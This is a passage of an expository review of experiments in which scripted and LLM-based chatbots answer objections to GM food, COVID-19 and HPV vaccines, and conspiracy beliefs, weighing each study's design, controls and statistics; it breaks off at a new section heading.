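# Sacha Altay's experiments with chatbots that answer objections about GMOs and COVID-19 vaccines

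## Why put counterarguments into a chatbot, and how did these chatbots work?

Between 2018 and 2022, the psychologist Sacha Altay and several colleagues built chatbots that answered common objections to genetically modified (GM) food and COVID-19 vaccines, and tested whether using them changed people's minds. The chatbots were scripted. Users chose questions from a menu and read answers that people had written in advance, but could not type questions of their own. The experiments are part of a longer debate among psychologists and science communicators about why sound information so often fails to persuade, and whether a machine could do some of the persuading that normally takes a person's time.

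Altay, who uses the surname Yesilaltay in his curriculum vitae, did his doctorate at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris from 2018 to 2021. His supervisor was Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean-Nicod. The case for the chatbots is based on a theory of human reasoning that Mercier developed with Dan Sperber.

### Objections that nobody answers

Mercier and Sperber hold that reason evolved because it lets people exchange arguments and justifications, as Chevallier and Mercier explain in *Confiance et hésitation face aux vaccins et à la vaccination*, a French dossier on vaccine hesitancy. On this account, reasoning works best among a few people who disagree and can answer one another, while a person reasoning alone mostly finds support for what they already think.

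In *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact on COVID-19 Vaccines*, the Communication Initiative summarises the reasoning of Altay, Mercier and colleagues. People who encounter a message meant to change their mind typically think of objections, whether or not they voice them. A leaflet cannot reply to these objections, so the reader's opinion changes little. This would explain why public information campaigns often fail to persuade. For example, someone reading a leaflet on how vaccines train the immune system might object that the COVID-19 vaccine was developed in under a year. If the leaflet doesn't address this, the rest of it, however accurate, does not answer their concern. A doctor could hear the objection and offer a rebuttal. The team argues that this is probably why discussion in small groups changes more minds than a plain presentation of arguments.

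This explanation is likely but not certain, because a discussion also differs from a leaflet in other ways. It lasts longer, usually conveys more information, and involves a person the listener may like or trust. Much of the later experimental work tests whether the difference central to the theory is the one that matters.

A health service also cannot arrange a face-to-face discussion with every hesitant person, as CNRS, the French national research centre, noted in *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, its press release on the vaccine study. Altay and Mercier guessed that many people share the same objections. If so, researchers can collect the common ones and write a rebuttal to each. A text containing all the rebuttals would be long and mostly irrelevant to any given reader, but a menu lets readers go straight to the objections they have.

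### The science festivals

Altay and his colleague Lakhlifi first tried discussion itself, in two studies they published in 2020. In October 2018 they ran a workshop called "The wall of fake news" at a science festival at Strasbourg University. The 103 participants did not know that GM food and vaccination would come up. Many were high-school students, and the median age bracket was 15 to 18.

Altay and Lakhlifi each led discussions with groups of one to six people for 10 to 30 minutes. They started with the shape of the Earth. Everyone believed it was round, so the leaders gave them a book of 200 supposed proofs that it is not. Participants could not refute the proofs but did not change their minds, which let the leaders bring up why people trust science they cannot check for themselves. The leaders then asked people what they thought about vaccines and GM food, had them guess how much evidence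 scientists had gathered, told them about the scientific consensus, and took questions until there were none left.

Participants rated each topic on a seven-point scale before and after, and put their answers in a ballot box. The average rating for GM food, where 1 meant certainly dangerous and 7 certainly harmless, rose from 3.55 to 5.29. Opinion of vaccines was already favourable and rose less, from 5.61 to 6.13. In May 2019 Altay and Lakhlifi repeated the exercise with 72 volunteers at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie, a science museum in Paris. They used six-point scales this time and numbered the questionnaires so that they could track each person's change. The rating for GM food rose from 3.26 to 4.63, and that for vaccines from 5.10 to 5.31.

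Altay and Lakhlifi used the numbered questionnaires to look for a "backfire effect", which some researchers had warned of, in which arguing with people about a heated subject strengthens the opinion they already hold. On GM food, 49 of the 72 participants changed their rating, and only three of them moved away from the scientific consensus. On vaccines, 19 changed their rating and five of them moved away. Altay and Lakhlifi call such cases rare, which is fair as a share of all participants, but on vaccines they were about a quarter of those who changed their rating.

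These are large shifts on GM food for half an hour of discussion. It is hard to tell what caused them, because there was no control group that did something else for comparison. In the same half hour, the leaders announced a consensus, taught people what counts as scientific evidence, answered objections and gave a lot of basic information. Participants often confused genetically modified organisms (GMOs) with pesticides, and hearing what a GMO is reduced some of their fears.

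The audience was also friendly to science. Visitors to science festivals tend to be more educated and more interested in science than the general public, and the Paris group rated its trust in the scientific community at about 80% before the discussion. Participants gave their second ratings minutes after the discussion, at a workshop run by the people who had just been arguing with them, so some may have changed their ratings out of politeness. Altay and Lakhlifi did not check whether the new opinions lasted after participants left.

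The workshops did show, though, that some common objections were easy to answer, which is useful for a chatbot because the answers can be written once and reused. Many science communicators favour simply telling the public how strongly scientists agree, an approach known as the gateway belief model. When Altay and Lakhlifi did this, participants raised counterarguments, such as scientists' conflicts of interest. A poster announcing the consensus would not have answered these, but the workshop leaders found them easy to deal with, partly because they were so common.

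### Inside the COVID-19 chatbot

Altay and colleagues built one chatbot about GMOs and another about COVID-19 vaccines. Altay, Anne-Sophie Hacquin, Coralie Chevallier and Mercier presented the vaccine chatbot in *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), after an experiment with 701 French participants that began in late December 2020.

Altay and his colleagues first collected people's reasons for wanting or refusing a COVID-19 vaccine from a survey of a representative sample of the French population. They added questions from press articles that refuted common myths and from health institutions' material. Then they drafted answers from publicly available sources and had several vaccination experts check them. The final set had 51 questions, each with an answer.

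According to The Communication Initiative, the vaccine chatbot first asked users whether they had any questions about the vaccines and offered six to choose from, including "Are COVID-19 vaccines safe?" Clicking a question brought up a prepared answer with links to scientific articles, agency reports, news stories and Wikipedia. Users could then choose from further questions that the answer might have left open. At any point, they could also click "Why should I trust you?" to read who the researchers were, who had funded the work and what its goals were. Users could stay as long as they liked, and half stayed for between 5 and 12 minutes.

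A woman who doubts the vaccines because they were developed so fast might start with the question about safety. The answer covers safety in general, so she picks the follow-up question closest to her worry, which asks whether the developers rushed. She opens a link in that answer to check a figure. Then she wonders who is giving her this information, so she clicks "Why should I trust you?" and reads about the researchers before moving on to whether she needs the vaccine at all. She has read only a handful of the answers, and another user might read entirely different ones.

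Her route is invented, but the topics are real. Brand and Stafford (2022) reused the French material for an experiment in Britain, described in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, and grouped it under headings that included safety, speed of development and necessity.

Later writers often discuss these experiments alongside newer ones on AI persuasion, but Altay's chatbots did not use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that composes a new reply to whatever the user types. As Brand and Stafford point out, users could not type freely, and the program did not compose replies for individuals. The chat window displayed a symbol to show that the bot was "typing", though the answers had been written weeks earlier. CNRS advertised "personalised responses", but they were personalised only in that users chose which ones to read.

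A large advantage of a fixed script is that experts can read every sentence before the public does. But the script can go out of date quickly. When Brand and Stafford took over the material in spring 2021, only months after the French experiment, they had to add the news about blood clots and the AstraZeneca vaccine and send the text to an epidemiologist for a new check. A fixed script also can't answer objections that aren't on its list.

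Mercier kept using scripted chatbots even after LLMs had become common. *Combattre l'hésitation vaccinale chez les adolescents* (Mercier and Pasquinelli, 2025) describes a randomised trial across 400 French middle schools. Some teachers received a vaccine chatbot whose script the team had written with experts, others received a teaching kit, and a third group covered vaccination without either. Pupils in the first two groups knew more about vaccines and viewed them more favourably than pupils in the third. The effects were small but reliable. Mercier and Pasquinelli list a version with generative AI as a possible extension.

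### Choice, reply, and the rest of the bundle

In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) wrote that they made their GMO chatbot to emulate "the most important traits of discussion". A menu reproduces only some traits of discussion. Users can choose which prepared answers to read, but they cannot get a reply composed for what they have just said.

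The workshop leaders in Strasbourg gave adaptive replies all day, and an LLM can do the same. In the experiment reported in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, people wrote their position on a political issue they cared about and their reasons for it, and an LLM replied in real time with arguments against what they had written.

The difference between a menu and a conversation matters for the theory of unanswered counterarguments. Suppose the woman using the menu worries specifically that nobody can know the ten-year effects of a vaccine that is less than a year old. The script contains a rebuttal to the most common version of her objection, which may not address this worry. A menu may work nearly as well as a conversation if a near match is good enough. But if people dismiss answers that miss their exact point, it lacks what was supposed to make discussion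 work, a reply to each person's own objections.

There is a second complication. Scripted chatbots bundle together at least three things that might each persuade people:

- **More information.** Users of the vaccine chatbot had 51 answers to draw on. The control condition read 93 words about how vaccines work.
- **Choice.** Users spent their time on the questions that bothered them.
- **A question-and-answer form.** The text states the doubt first and then responds to it, where a leaflet usually argues only its own side. Static text, which does not respond to its reader, can have this form too.

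Brand and Stafford add two more candidates, the time people spend with the material and the statement about why they should trust it.

Comparing the whole chatbot with a 93-word text shows only whether the chatbot works as a package, which was all Altay's team set out to learn from the vaccine experiment. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers would need to give one group the menu and another the same answers as static text. To isolate the effect of form, they would hold the amount of information constant and present it to some people as objections with rebuttals and to others as ordinary prose. The results so far are consistent with choice having a modest effect. The vaccine chatbot outperformed the short text in the first measurements, but the GMO chatbot showed no sign of outperforming a full list of the same arguments. In the thesis abstract that ENS published to announce his defence,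 Altay writes that the "dialogical structure" of the GMO chatbot seemed to matter more than its interactivity.

The same abstract includes the broader claim that people are not stupid and move towards good arguments when given them. Altay contrasts this with what he regards as an overblown fear of misinformation, which by his figures makes up about 1% of the news people consume online. He worries more about the many people who distrust reliable sources and do not follow the news. If he is right, shielding people from bad arguments matters less than giving them good ones, which a chatbot can do cheaply.

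His experiments support half of this. On average, people who received well-sourced arguments for the scientific consensus moved towards it. To show that they were responding to the quality of the arguments, and would not have followed any confident list of points, an experiment would also have to give people bad arguments and find that they didn't change their minds. The closest thing to such a test was a session in Strasbourg using a flat-Earth book. Participants could not answer its 200 proofs but still rated the Earth as round, at 6.83 out of 7 before the session and 6.94 after. They kept this view because they trusted the science that the Earth is round, not because they had found the flaws in the proofs. Many of them had arrived without that trust in the science on GM food.

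## Did the GMO chatbot persuade people better than a list of arguments?

In a 2022 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, Altay, Schwartz, Hacquin, Allard, Blancke and Mercier compared a chatbot that answered objections to GM food with a page listing the same objections and answers. The chatbot improved attitudes more than a short text did, but not more than the full page.

### The four conditions

The experiment compared four groups. The first read a short description of GMOs, which Altay's thesis abstract on the ENS website calls a "non-persuasive control text". The second read a paragraph about the scientific consensus. The third saw all the common objections to GMOs at once, each with its rebuttal. The fourth used the chatbot, which let them choose which of the same objections and rebuttals to read.

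Brand and Stafford summarise the results:

| The chatbot compared with | Did it do better? | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of GMOs | Yes | Any attempt to persuade, the rebuttals, the amount of text, the menu |
| Consensus paragraph | Yes | The rebuttals, the amount of text, the menu |
| Full list of objections and rebuttals | No | The menu, and how much of the material people saw |

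The comparison with the short description shows that the chatbot as a whole persuades people. If simply being asked twice about GM food makes people rate it more favourably, those who read the description should also do so.

The consensus paragraph is a tougher comparison, since many science communicators would use one. The chatbot's advantage over it fits what happened in Strasbourg, where participants raised objections when told of a consensus. But the paragraph was also much shorter than a set of rebuttals, and a longer text explaining how scientists reached the consensus and who paid for the research might have done better.

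The comparison with the full list comes closest to isolating the effect of choice, because only that list contained the same arguments as the chatbot. But list readers had every argument in front of them, while chatbot users saw only the ones they clicked on. If choice and extra arguments both help persuade people, the first would favor the chatbot and the second the list, so the two effects could cancel out.

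People used the menu much as the theory of unanswered counterarguments predicts, tending to choose the points they disagreed with. Brand and Stafford report that for three out of four arguments, the best predictor of whether users selected an argument was how negatively they had viewed it beforehand. Yet choosing arguments this way did not give them a detectable advantage over people who were given the whole list.

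One possible reason is that people can also choose what to read in a list. Someone who worries about health can skip the paragraph on the environment. Researchers can remove that choice only by deciding what each person reads, as Brand and Stafford later did when they showed one group randomly selected answers about COVID-19 vaccines.

### Why "no better" does not mean "equally good"

The experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot and the list work equally well. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a comparison can fall short of statistical significance either because there is no difference large enough to matter or because the experiment could not detect one. An experiment can miss such a difference if it has too few participants or their answers vary too much.

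Researchers can distinguish these cases with an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference they would care about, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. One way to check is to calculate a 90% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of differences compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies within the limits they set, they can treat the two conditions as equivalent for practical purposes.

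As a made-up example, suppose a health agency would build a chatbot only if it beat the list by at least 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If the interval for the chatbot's advantage ran from −0.1 to 0.1, the agency could drop the idea. An interval from −0.5 to 0.5 would also count as "no significant difference", but the agency would learn very little from it, because the advantage could still be larger than 0.3. The agency needs only the half of the equivalence test that rules out an advantage of 0.3 or more, because it will stick with the list whether the chatbot is slightly worse or much worse.

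In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) cite the GMO chatbot as no better than a list of arguments. In their own experiment, they recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory but weren't certain of it. Some discussed their reasons and doubts with an AI chatbot, while others reflected on their reasons or their doubts without one. Belief weakened in every group, and no two groups differed significantly.

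However, the p-values for these comparisons ranged from 0.074 to 0.915. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. "No significant difference" therefore describes both a result close to the cut-off (0.074) and one that offers no evidence of a difference (0.915).

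The GMO experiment probably rules out a large advantage for the chatbot over the list. It detected the chatbot's advantage over the consensus paragraph, so if the groups were of similar size, it would probably have detected an equally large advantage over the list. The chatbot could still be slightly more or slightly less persuasive than the list.

The experiment's conditions also suited a list, because people in a study read what researchers put in front of them. A visitor to a health service's website might close a long page of mostly irrelevant rebuttals after a few lines, but still click through a chatbot's menu. The experiment does not show how often that would happen.

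### Did the extra minutes change people's minds?

Participants spent longer on average with the full list than in the other conditions. The time people spent with the text or chatbot statistically accounted for part of its effect on their attitudes to GM food. This is known as mediation, where a treatment affects an outcome through an intermediate step.

This does not show that spending more time caused people to change their minds. Altay and his colleagues assigned each person to a condition, but participants chose how long to stay. People who are curious about GM food may read for longer and also be more willing to change their minds. Being persuaded could also lead people to read for longer, because someone who finds the first answer convincing has a reason to read the next one.

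Randomised trials in medicine have the same problem. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* gives an example from the SARAH trial, where a moderately strong unmeasured influence on both the intermediate step and the outcome would have reduced the estimated indirect effect to zero. Randomising the treatment does not solve this. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* points out that researchers usually can't assign people a level of the intermediate step, because it depends on how they respond to the treatment.

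Time is also hard to separate from the amount of text. A set of rebuttals takes longer to read than a paragraph, so the extra minutes may reflect extra arguments. To test the effect of time alone, a researcher could give everyone the same rebuttals and keep one group on the page for two minutes and another for six. But this would control only how long the page was open, since some people would stop reading early.

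If time caused the change in attitudes, the list should have had an advantage over the chatbot, because people spent longer with it. It may have had a small one. Or the chatbot may have made up for the shorter visits by letting people go straight to the answers they needed. In that case, letting people choose what to read would persuade them just as much in less time, a benefit that comparing final attitudes would not reveal.

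### Was it the form or the arguments?

The comparison with the list is also relevant to Altay's view that the chatbot's "dialogical structure" mattered more than its interactivity, because the list and the chatbot both followed each objection with a reply, but only the chatbot was interactive.

The experiment gives some support to the part about interactivity, with the reservations above. It can't show how much the objection-and-reply structure mattered, because the two conditions with that structure were also the only two with detailed arguments. The short description and the consensus paragraph had neither. The arguments might have worked just as well if they had been written as ordinary prose that never mentioned an objection, but no group read them in that form.

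Brand and Stafford interpret the same results more cautiously. They suggest that the chatbot succeeded because it gave people access to the counterarguments, not because of the choice among them. This leaves open whether the form or the content of the answers persuaded people.

Education researchers have compared the two forms directly, using refutation texts, which state a misconception, say it is wrong and explain why. According to *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, most studies find that students correct their misconceptions more often after reading these than after ordinary exposition, though a smaller number find no difference. This makes Altay's reading plausible, but results from students learning about science may not fully apply to shoppers forming an opinion of GM food.

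Challenger, Sumner and Bott (2022), in *COVID-19 myth-busting*, compared three formats for corrections on a subject closer to Altay's. They randomly assigned British adults to see 11 myths corrected in one of the formats. In the question-and-answer format, a correction might consist of the question of whether the vaccine was mandatory, followed by the answer that it was not. The fact-only format gave just the correct statement, and the fact-myth format added that some people wrongly believed otherwise. The main analysis covered 1,291 people who rated the myths before the corrections, immediately after them and 6 to 20 days later.

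All three formats reduced belief in the myths, with no overall difference between them. Among people who had strongly believed a myth, questions and answers worked better than bare facts immediately afterwards, and Challenger and colleagues replicated this in a second sample of 2,084 people. They could no longer detect that advantage at the later follow-up. They stress that the format had a small effect compared with correcting the myth at all.

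If GM food is similar, most of the chatbot's advantage over the consensus paragraph came from the content of its rebuttals, and perhaps a little came from the question-and-answer format. The comparison is imperfect because whether a vaccine is mandatory is a simple matter of fact, while attitudes to GM food also depend on people's values and whom they trust. Answering a person's own objection may therefore matter more for GM food.

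### Discussing GM food with DeepSeek

Unlike the menu, an LLM can give such a reply. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss GM food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese LLM. Participants began with their main concerns about the economic, ecological, health or moral effects of GM food, then asked one to five more questions. They were mostly young and urban, and 94% had some college education.

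The four conditions differed only in the hidden instructions that the researchers gave the model. The researchers always told it to act as an expert on GM food. The control instructions contained nothing about the user. The other three sets included the user's demographic details, such as age and education, how risky the user thought GM food was, or both.

Across all four groups, the average attitude to GM food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Willingness to buy, eat and share it rose from 3.59 to 4.61. Personalisation added little to this:

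| Information about the user | Extra gain in attitude over the control condition | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 0.06 points | 0.494 |
| Perceived risk | 0.11 points | 0.222 |
| Both | 0.19 points | 0.031 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps only when it combines both kinds of information, but the results don't quite support the "only". The combined version gained 0.09 points more than the one based on perceived risk alone, which is about the size of the statistical uncertainty on each estimate. The fact that one result was significant and the other was not doesn't show that the two versions differed. A single p-value of 0.031 among three comparisons against the control is also fairly weak evidence.

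The subgroup results have the same weakness. The combined version had a significant extra effect among the 257 people who saw GM food as less risky (0.26 points), but not among the 556 who saw it as more risky (0.16 points). Xi and colleagues suggest in one place that ordinary conversation had already moved the more worried group as far as it would go. Elsewhere they suggest that political concerns about GM food made this group hard to move. Either explanation could be true, but the difference between the subgroups may also be due to chance.

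People in the control condition also typed in their concerns and got replies adapted to them, which Altay's menu did not offer. The experiment therefore tests whether a user profile makes those replies more persuasive, and the profile seems to help slightly, if at all.

Because every group in the study talked to a chatbot, the study cannot show what the conversation itself contributed. Attitudes may have risen partly because people answered the same questions twice or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Part of the rise is probably real, since in Altay's experiment people who could read rebuttals were more favourable afterwards than people who read a neutral text. But a written list might have produced the same rise.

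A list would also have been easier to check. Xi and colleagues examined a random sample of the conversations and could trace 88% of the model's factual claims to credible sources. If they had added a fifth group that read a fixed list of answers to the common objections, they could have repeated Altay's comparison using a chatbot that can reply to what people say.

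## Did the COVID-19 vaccine chatbot change minds, and did the change last?

People who used the vaccine chatbot became more favourable to COVID-19 vaccines and more willing to get vaccinated. When Altay's team surveyed them again one to two weeks later, they no longer differed from people who had read a short text instead.

### Before and after the chatbot

In late December 2020, the team randomly assigned 701 people in France either to use the chatbot for as long as they liked or to read the 93-word text. Both groups rated the vaccines on five points, such as safety and effectiveness, and said whether they intended to get vaccinated.

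CNRS reports 338 chatbot users and 305 controls, a total of 643 people. Neither CNRS, in its press release, nor The Communication Initiative, in its summary, explains what happened to the other 58 participants. If they dropped out partway, the result could be slightly inaccurate, because people who disliked the chatbot may have been the most likely to leave.

Among the 338 chatbot users, opinion moved as follows:

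| | Before | After | Change in the group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude to the vaccines | 145 (43%) | 199 (59%) | up 16 percentage points |
| Did not want to be vaccinated | 123 (36%) | 99 (29%) | down 7 percentage points |

The press release describes the same changes as a 37% increase in positive views and a 20% fall in refusals. Both figures are correct but relative to the starting numbers. The 54 additional people with positive attitudes are equal to 37% of the 145 who were positive at the start, but only 16% of everyone who used the chatbot.

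Attitudes barely changed in the control group, so answering the same questions twice does not explain the shift. Comparing the two groups, Altay and colleagues report a larger effect on attitudes (a regression coefficient of 0.23) than on intentions (0.12), so some people apparently came to view the vaccines more favorably without deciding to get one.

The chatbot also had an effect among the third of participants with the most negative attitudes, and among the third least willing to be vaccinated. Since 36% of chatbot users refused the vaccine at the start, the least willing third must have been almost all refusers. The team concluded there was no backfire effect. CNRS is more cautious and says it remains to be shown whether the chatbot works equally well on the people most resistant to vaccination. Both could be right, because refusers can soften on average even if a committed few do not.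 The participants were also younger and more educated than the French population.

According to The Communication Initiative, 45% of users said they had tried to convince other people, typically between two and five, of their position on the vaccines. Of these, 72% said they had used information from the chatbot, or about a third of all users. CNRS takes this as evidence that a chatbot can indirectly reach a very large audience. But the question covered any position on the vaccines, so some of these users may have argued against vaccination. The figures also don't show whether they convinced anyone.

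### One to two weeks later

In early January 2021, the second survey found no significant difference between the groups in attitudes or intentions. French media were covering the start of the vaccination campaign intensively at the time. Altay's team suggest either that chatbot users kept their more favourable views and the control group caught up by following the news, or that chatbot users soon returned to their original views and the news then made both groups more favourable.

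Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups began at 3.0 on a five-point scale, the chatbot raised its users to 3.5, and both groups were at 3.5 in January. Under the first explanation, the users stayed at 3.5 throughout. Under the second, they dropped to 3.0 within days and then climbed back. The January results would be the same either way, so to tell the explanations apart, the team would have needed another survey a few days after the experiment, or a repeat of the experiment in a month when vaccines were not in the news.

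The researchers favour the first explanation but accept that the evidence is inconclusive. Even if they are right, the chatbot only sped up a change that the control group made without it. That could still be useful when people have to decide quickly, or where the news is less informative, but the experiment did not test either situation. The second survey may also have missed a small lasting advantage.

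CNRS's press release includes the figures on people sharing the information, but it does not mention that the groups had converged. It says only that a lasting effect has yet to be shown.

Researchers in Paris planned to test the same chatbot on French healthcare workers who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine, according to a listing on a website that tracks clinical trials (Syfrah, 2021). Their target was 200 participants. The control group would read a short text, and the researchers would survey participants again after 15 days. The trial finished in October 2021, but the listing contains no results.

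### What a 93-word text can and cannot control for

The short control text was meant to address demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. It is a reasonable control for testing the chatbot as a whole.

It probably doesn't remove demand effects completely, though. Someone who has spent ten minutes reading answers to objections about vaccines can guess what the researchers want to hear much more easily than someone who has read one paragraph on how vaccines work. Brand and Stafford add that the control text was anonymous, while chatbot users could find out who had written the answers. This difference in authorship information, the chatbot's extra content, and its menu could each explain some of the effect.

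### Chosen answers against random ones

In a British experiment, Brand and Stafford tested the effect of the chatbot's menu separately from the rest of the chatbot. In May 2021 they recruited 716 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All had previously told Prolific that they were against COVID-19 vaccines (479 people) or neutral about them (237).

Brand and Stafford turned the updated French material into 20 short dialogues of 200 to 500 words, four on each of five topics. Each participant read four dialogues on different topics. Half the participants chose theirs, and the other half got a random selection. Both groups first read the same statement about who the researchers were and why they had no stake in the vaccines.

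Before collecting the data, Brand and Stafford predicted that people who chose their dialogues would become more willing to be vaccinated, improve their attitudes more, and find the experience more engaging. None of these predictions held. Refusals fell in both groups, and by slightly more in the group that had no choice:

| Did not intend to be vaccinated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their dialogues | 194 of 357 (54%) | 167 (47%) |
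| Random dialogues | 189 of 359 (53%) | 150 (42%) |
| Everyone | 383 of 716 (53%) | 317 (44%) |

This is stronger evidence against a benefit from choice than the GMO experiment, which did not find a difference between the chatbot and the full list. Brand and Stafford report an 89% credible interval, which has an 89% probability of containing the true effect, given their model and data. About 13% of participants became more willing to be vaccinated, and the interval runs from choice lowering that share by about five percentage points to raising it by about two.

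However, the experiment gave people fairly limited choice. A person whose only worry was safety could read one dialogue about it and then had to move to other topics, whereas a user of the French chatbot could keep asking follow-up questions. The random dialogues were also relevant, because the French team had written the material to answer common concerns. The experiment suggests that people don't need to pick the answers themselves if all the answers address common worries among hesitant people.

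Of the 93 people who became more willing to be vaccinated, most (62) moved only from "no" to "undecided". Another 25 moved from "undecided" to "yes", and only six from "no" to "yes". It follows from the totals that at most ten people became less willing.

Every participant read four dialogues, so there was no group without information to show how much opinion would have shifted anyway. Some of the change could be regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one next time, because some of them first answered carelessly or in an unusual mood. Brand and Stafford reply that this should have produced the biggest changes among participants who had opposed the vaccines, but they were less likely than neutral participants to become more willing to be vaccinated.

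Another reason to doubt that regression to the mean explains much of the change is that participants qualified for the study with answers they had given before it began. In the study's first questionnaire, 145 of them already said they intended to be vaccinated, so some of the drift towards moderate answers had probably already happened.

Demand effects are harder to dismiss. The French control group's attitudes hardly moved between two rounds of questions, which is some evidence against such effects, but those people had read only 93 words. Brand and Stafford did not survey their participants again later, so their replication covers only the immediate effect.

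Brand and Stafford conclude that the key is an engaging experience that gets people to spend time with the information. Participants who spent longer than the median of four minutes improved their attitudes more, but they were no more likely to increase their intention to be vaccinated. Brand and Stafford did not assign people to more and less engaging versions, so their conclusion has the same weakness as the findings about time in the GMO experiment.

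### Chatbots against government health materials

A later trial included a group that received no information and a group that read a serious text. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. Their children were old enough for the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. HPV causes cervical and other cancers. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating their child within a year at 27 out of 100.

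About a week after that first survey, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups of about 324. One group received no message. Another read 589 to 680 words from their own country's health authorities, on a page that stayed open for at least three minutes. The other two groups talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 LLM from OpenAI. The researchers prompted the model to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating their child. One version of the chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, and the other kept to three conversational sentences per reply.

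The parents then rated the likelihood again, immediately and after 15 and 45 days. The table shows how many points higher each group was than the group with no message, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Immediately | 15 days | 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government materials | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) |
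| Chatbot, conversational style | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

The usual-style chatbot produced an immediate gain of 12 points compared with no message, but it had no advantage over the government materials, and the conversational version did significantly worse than those materials. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." The French experiment compared its chatbot with a 93-word text, which is much closer to no message than to 600 words from a health authority.

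Only the chatbot tailored its replies to each parent's main objection, but the government materials also covered common objections. The Canadian text had a section on vaccine safety, and parents rated side effects as their most important reason for not vaccinating. If tailored replies were much more persuasive than general answers to the same concerns, the chatbot should have clearly outperformed the materials. The confidence interval for the usual-style version runs from about six points worse than the materials to about three points better, so a small advantage is still possible. A newer model might also do better than GPT-4o.

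The follow-up results are less clear than the researchers' summary suggests. Sehgal and colleagues write that only the materials had a durable effect, because after 45 days only the materials still differed significantly from no message. But the usual-style chatbot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and neither chatbot differed significantly from the materials in direct comparisons. All three effects shrank by more than half within 15 days and then changed little. The trial also had fewer participants than planned, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have hidden real differences at 45 days.

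None of the three significantly increased the number of children reported by their parents as vaccinated. Only 82 children had been vaccinated by day 45, too few for a precise comparison. For the usual-style chatbot, the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of vaccination to more than triple the odds. Forty-five days may also have been too short, since parents had to arrange an appointment.

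The trial's evidence on whether people prefer a chatbot to a page of text is mixed. Parents spent 69 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the materials. But 72 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot quit the second survey before answering the main question, compared with nine of the 325 assigned to the materials. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which works only if the parents who left resembled those who stayed in the ways that matter.

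Intentions may also be a poor measure of a chatbot's effect. Hou and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, compared two weeks of access to an LLM chatbot with usual care among parents of middle-school girls in China. In the chatbot group, 49% of parents consulted a health professional about the vaccine, versus 18% with usual care. Yet willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. Most of these parents were already willing, so the chatbot may have prompted them to act on a decision they had already made. The usual-care group received no extra material, so a reminder or a good leaflet might have had the same effect.

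### Results outside the survey panel

Mercier's trial in French schools was a harder test than the comparison with the 93-word text, because the control pupils also had lessons on vaccines. The trial enrolled 8,590 pupils, according to Veeva's *testing the effectiveness of two interventions to reduce vaccine hesitancy among adolescents*. Its small effects suggest that a scripted chatbot can add something to normal teaching.

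Chatbots on messaging apps in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore had mixed results in 2022, according to *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023). In Thailand, 4% of parents who used a chatbot lost confidence in the vaccines' effectiveness, against 17% of those who didn't. But in Hong Kong, 26% of parents who used one became less willing to vaccinate their child, against 12% of those who didn't, and in Singapore, 29% of parents who used one lost confidence in the vaccines' safety, against 10%. Only 748 of the 2,045 people enrolled remained in the analysis, and the researchers compared many outcomes across five groups, so chance or uneven dropout could explain some of the results, both good and bad.

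## Do conversations with language models persuade better than written arguments?

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that a short conversation with an LLM could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants each described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The model summarized this in one statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory, responding to their evidence, and they rated the statement again. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later.

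This was surprising because corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Just the Facts*, 2026). But the control group for these debunking dialogues talked to the model about an unrelated topic, so the experiment could not show whether a conversation was needed to persuade people.

### Dialogue against a fact sheet

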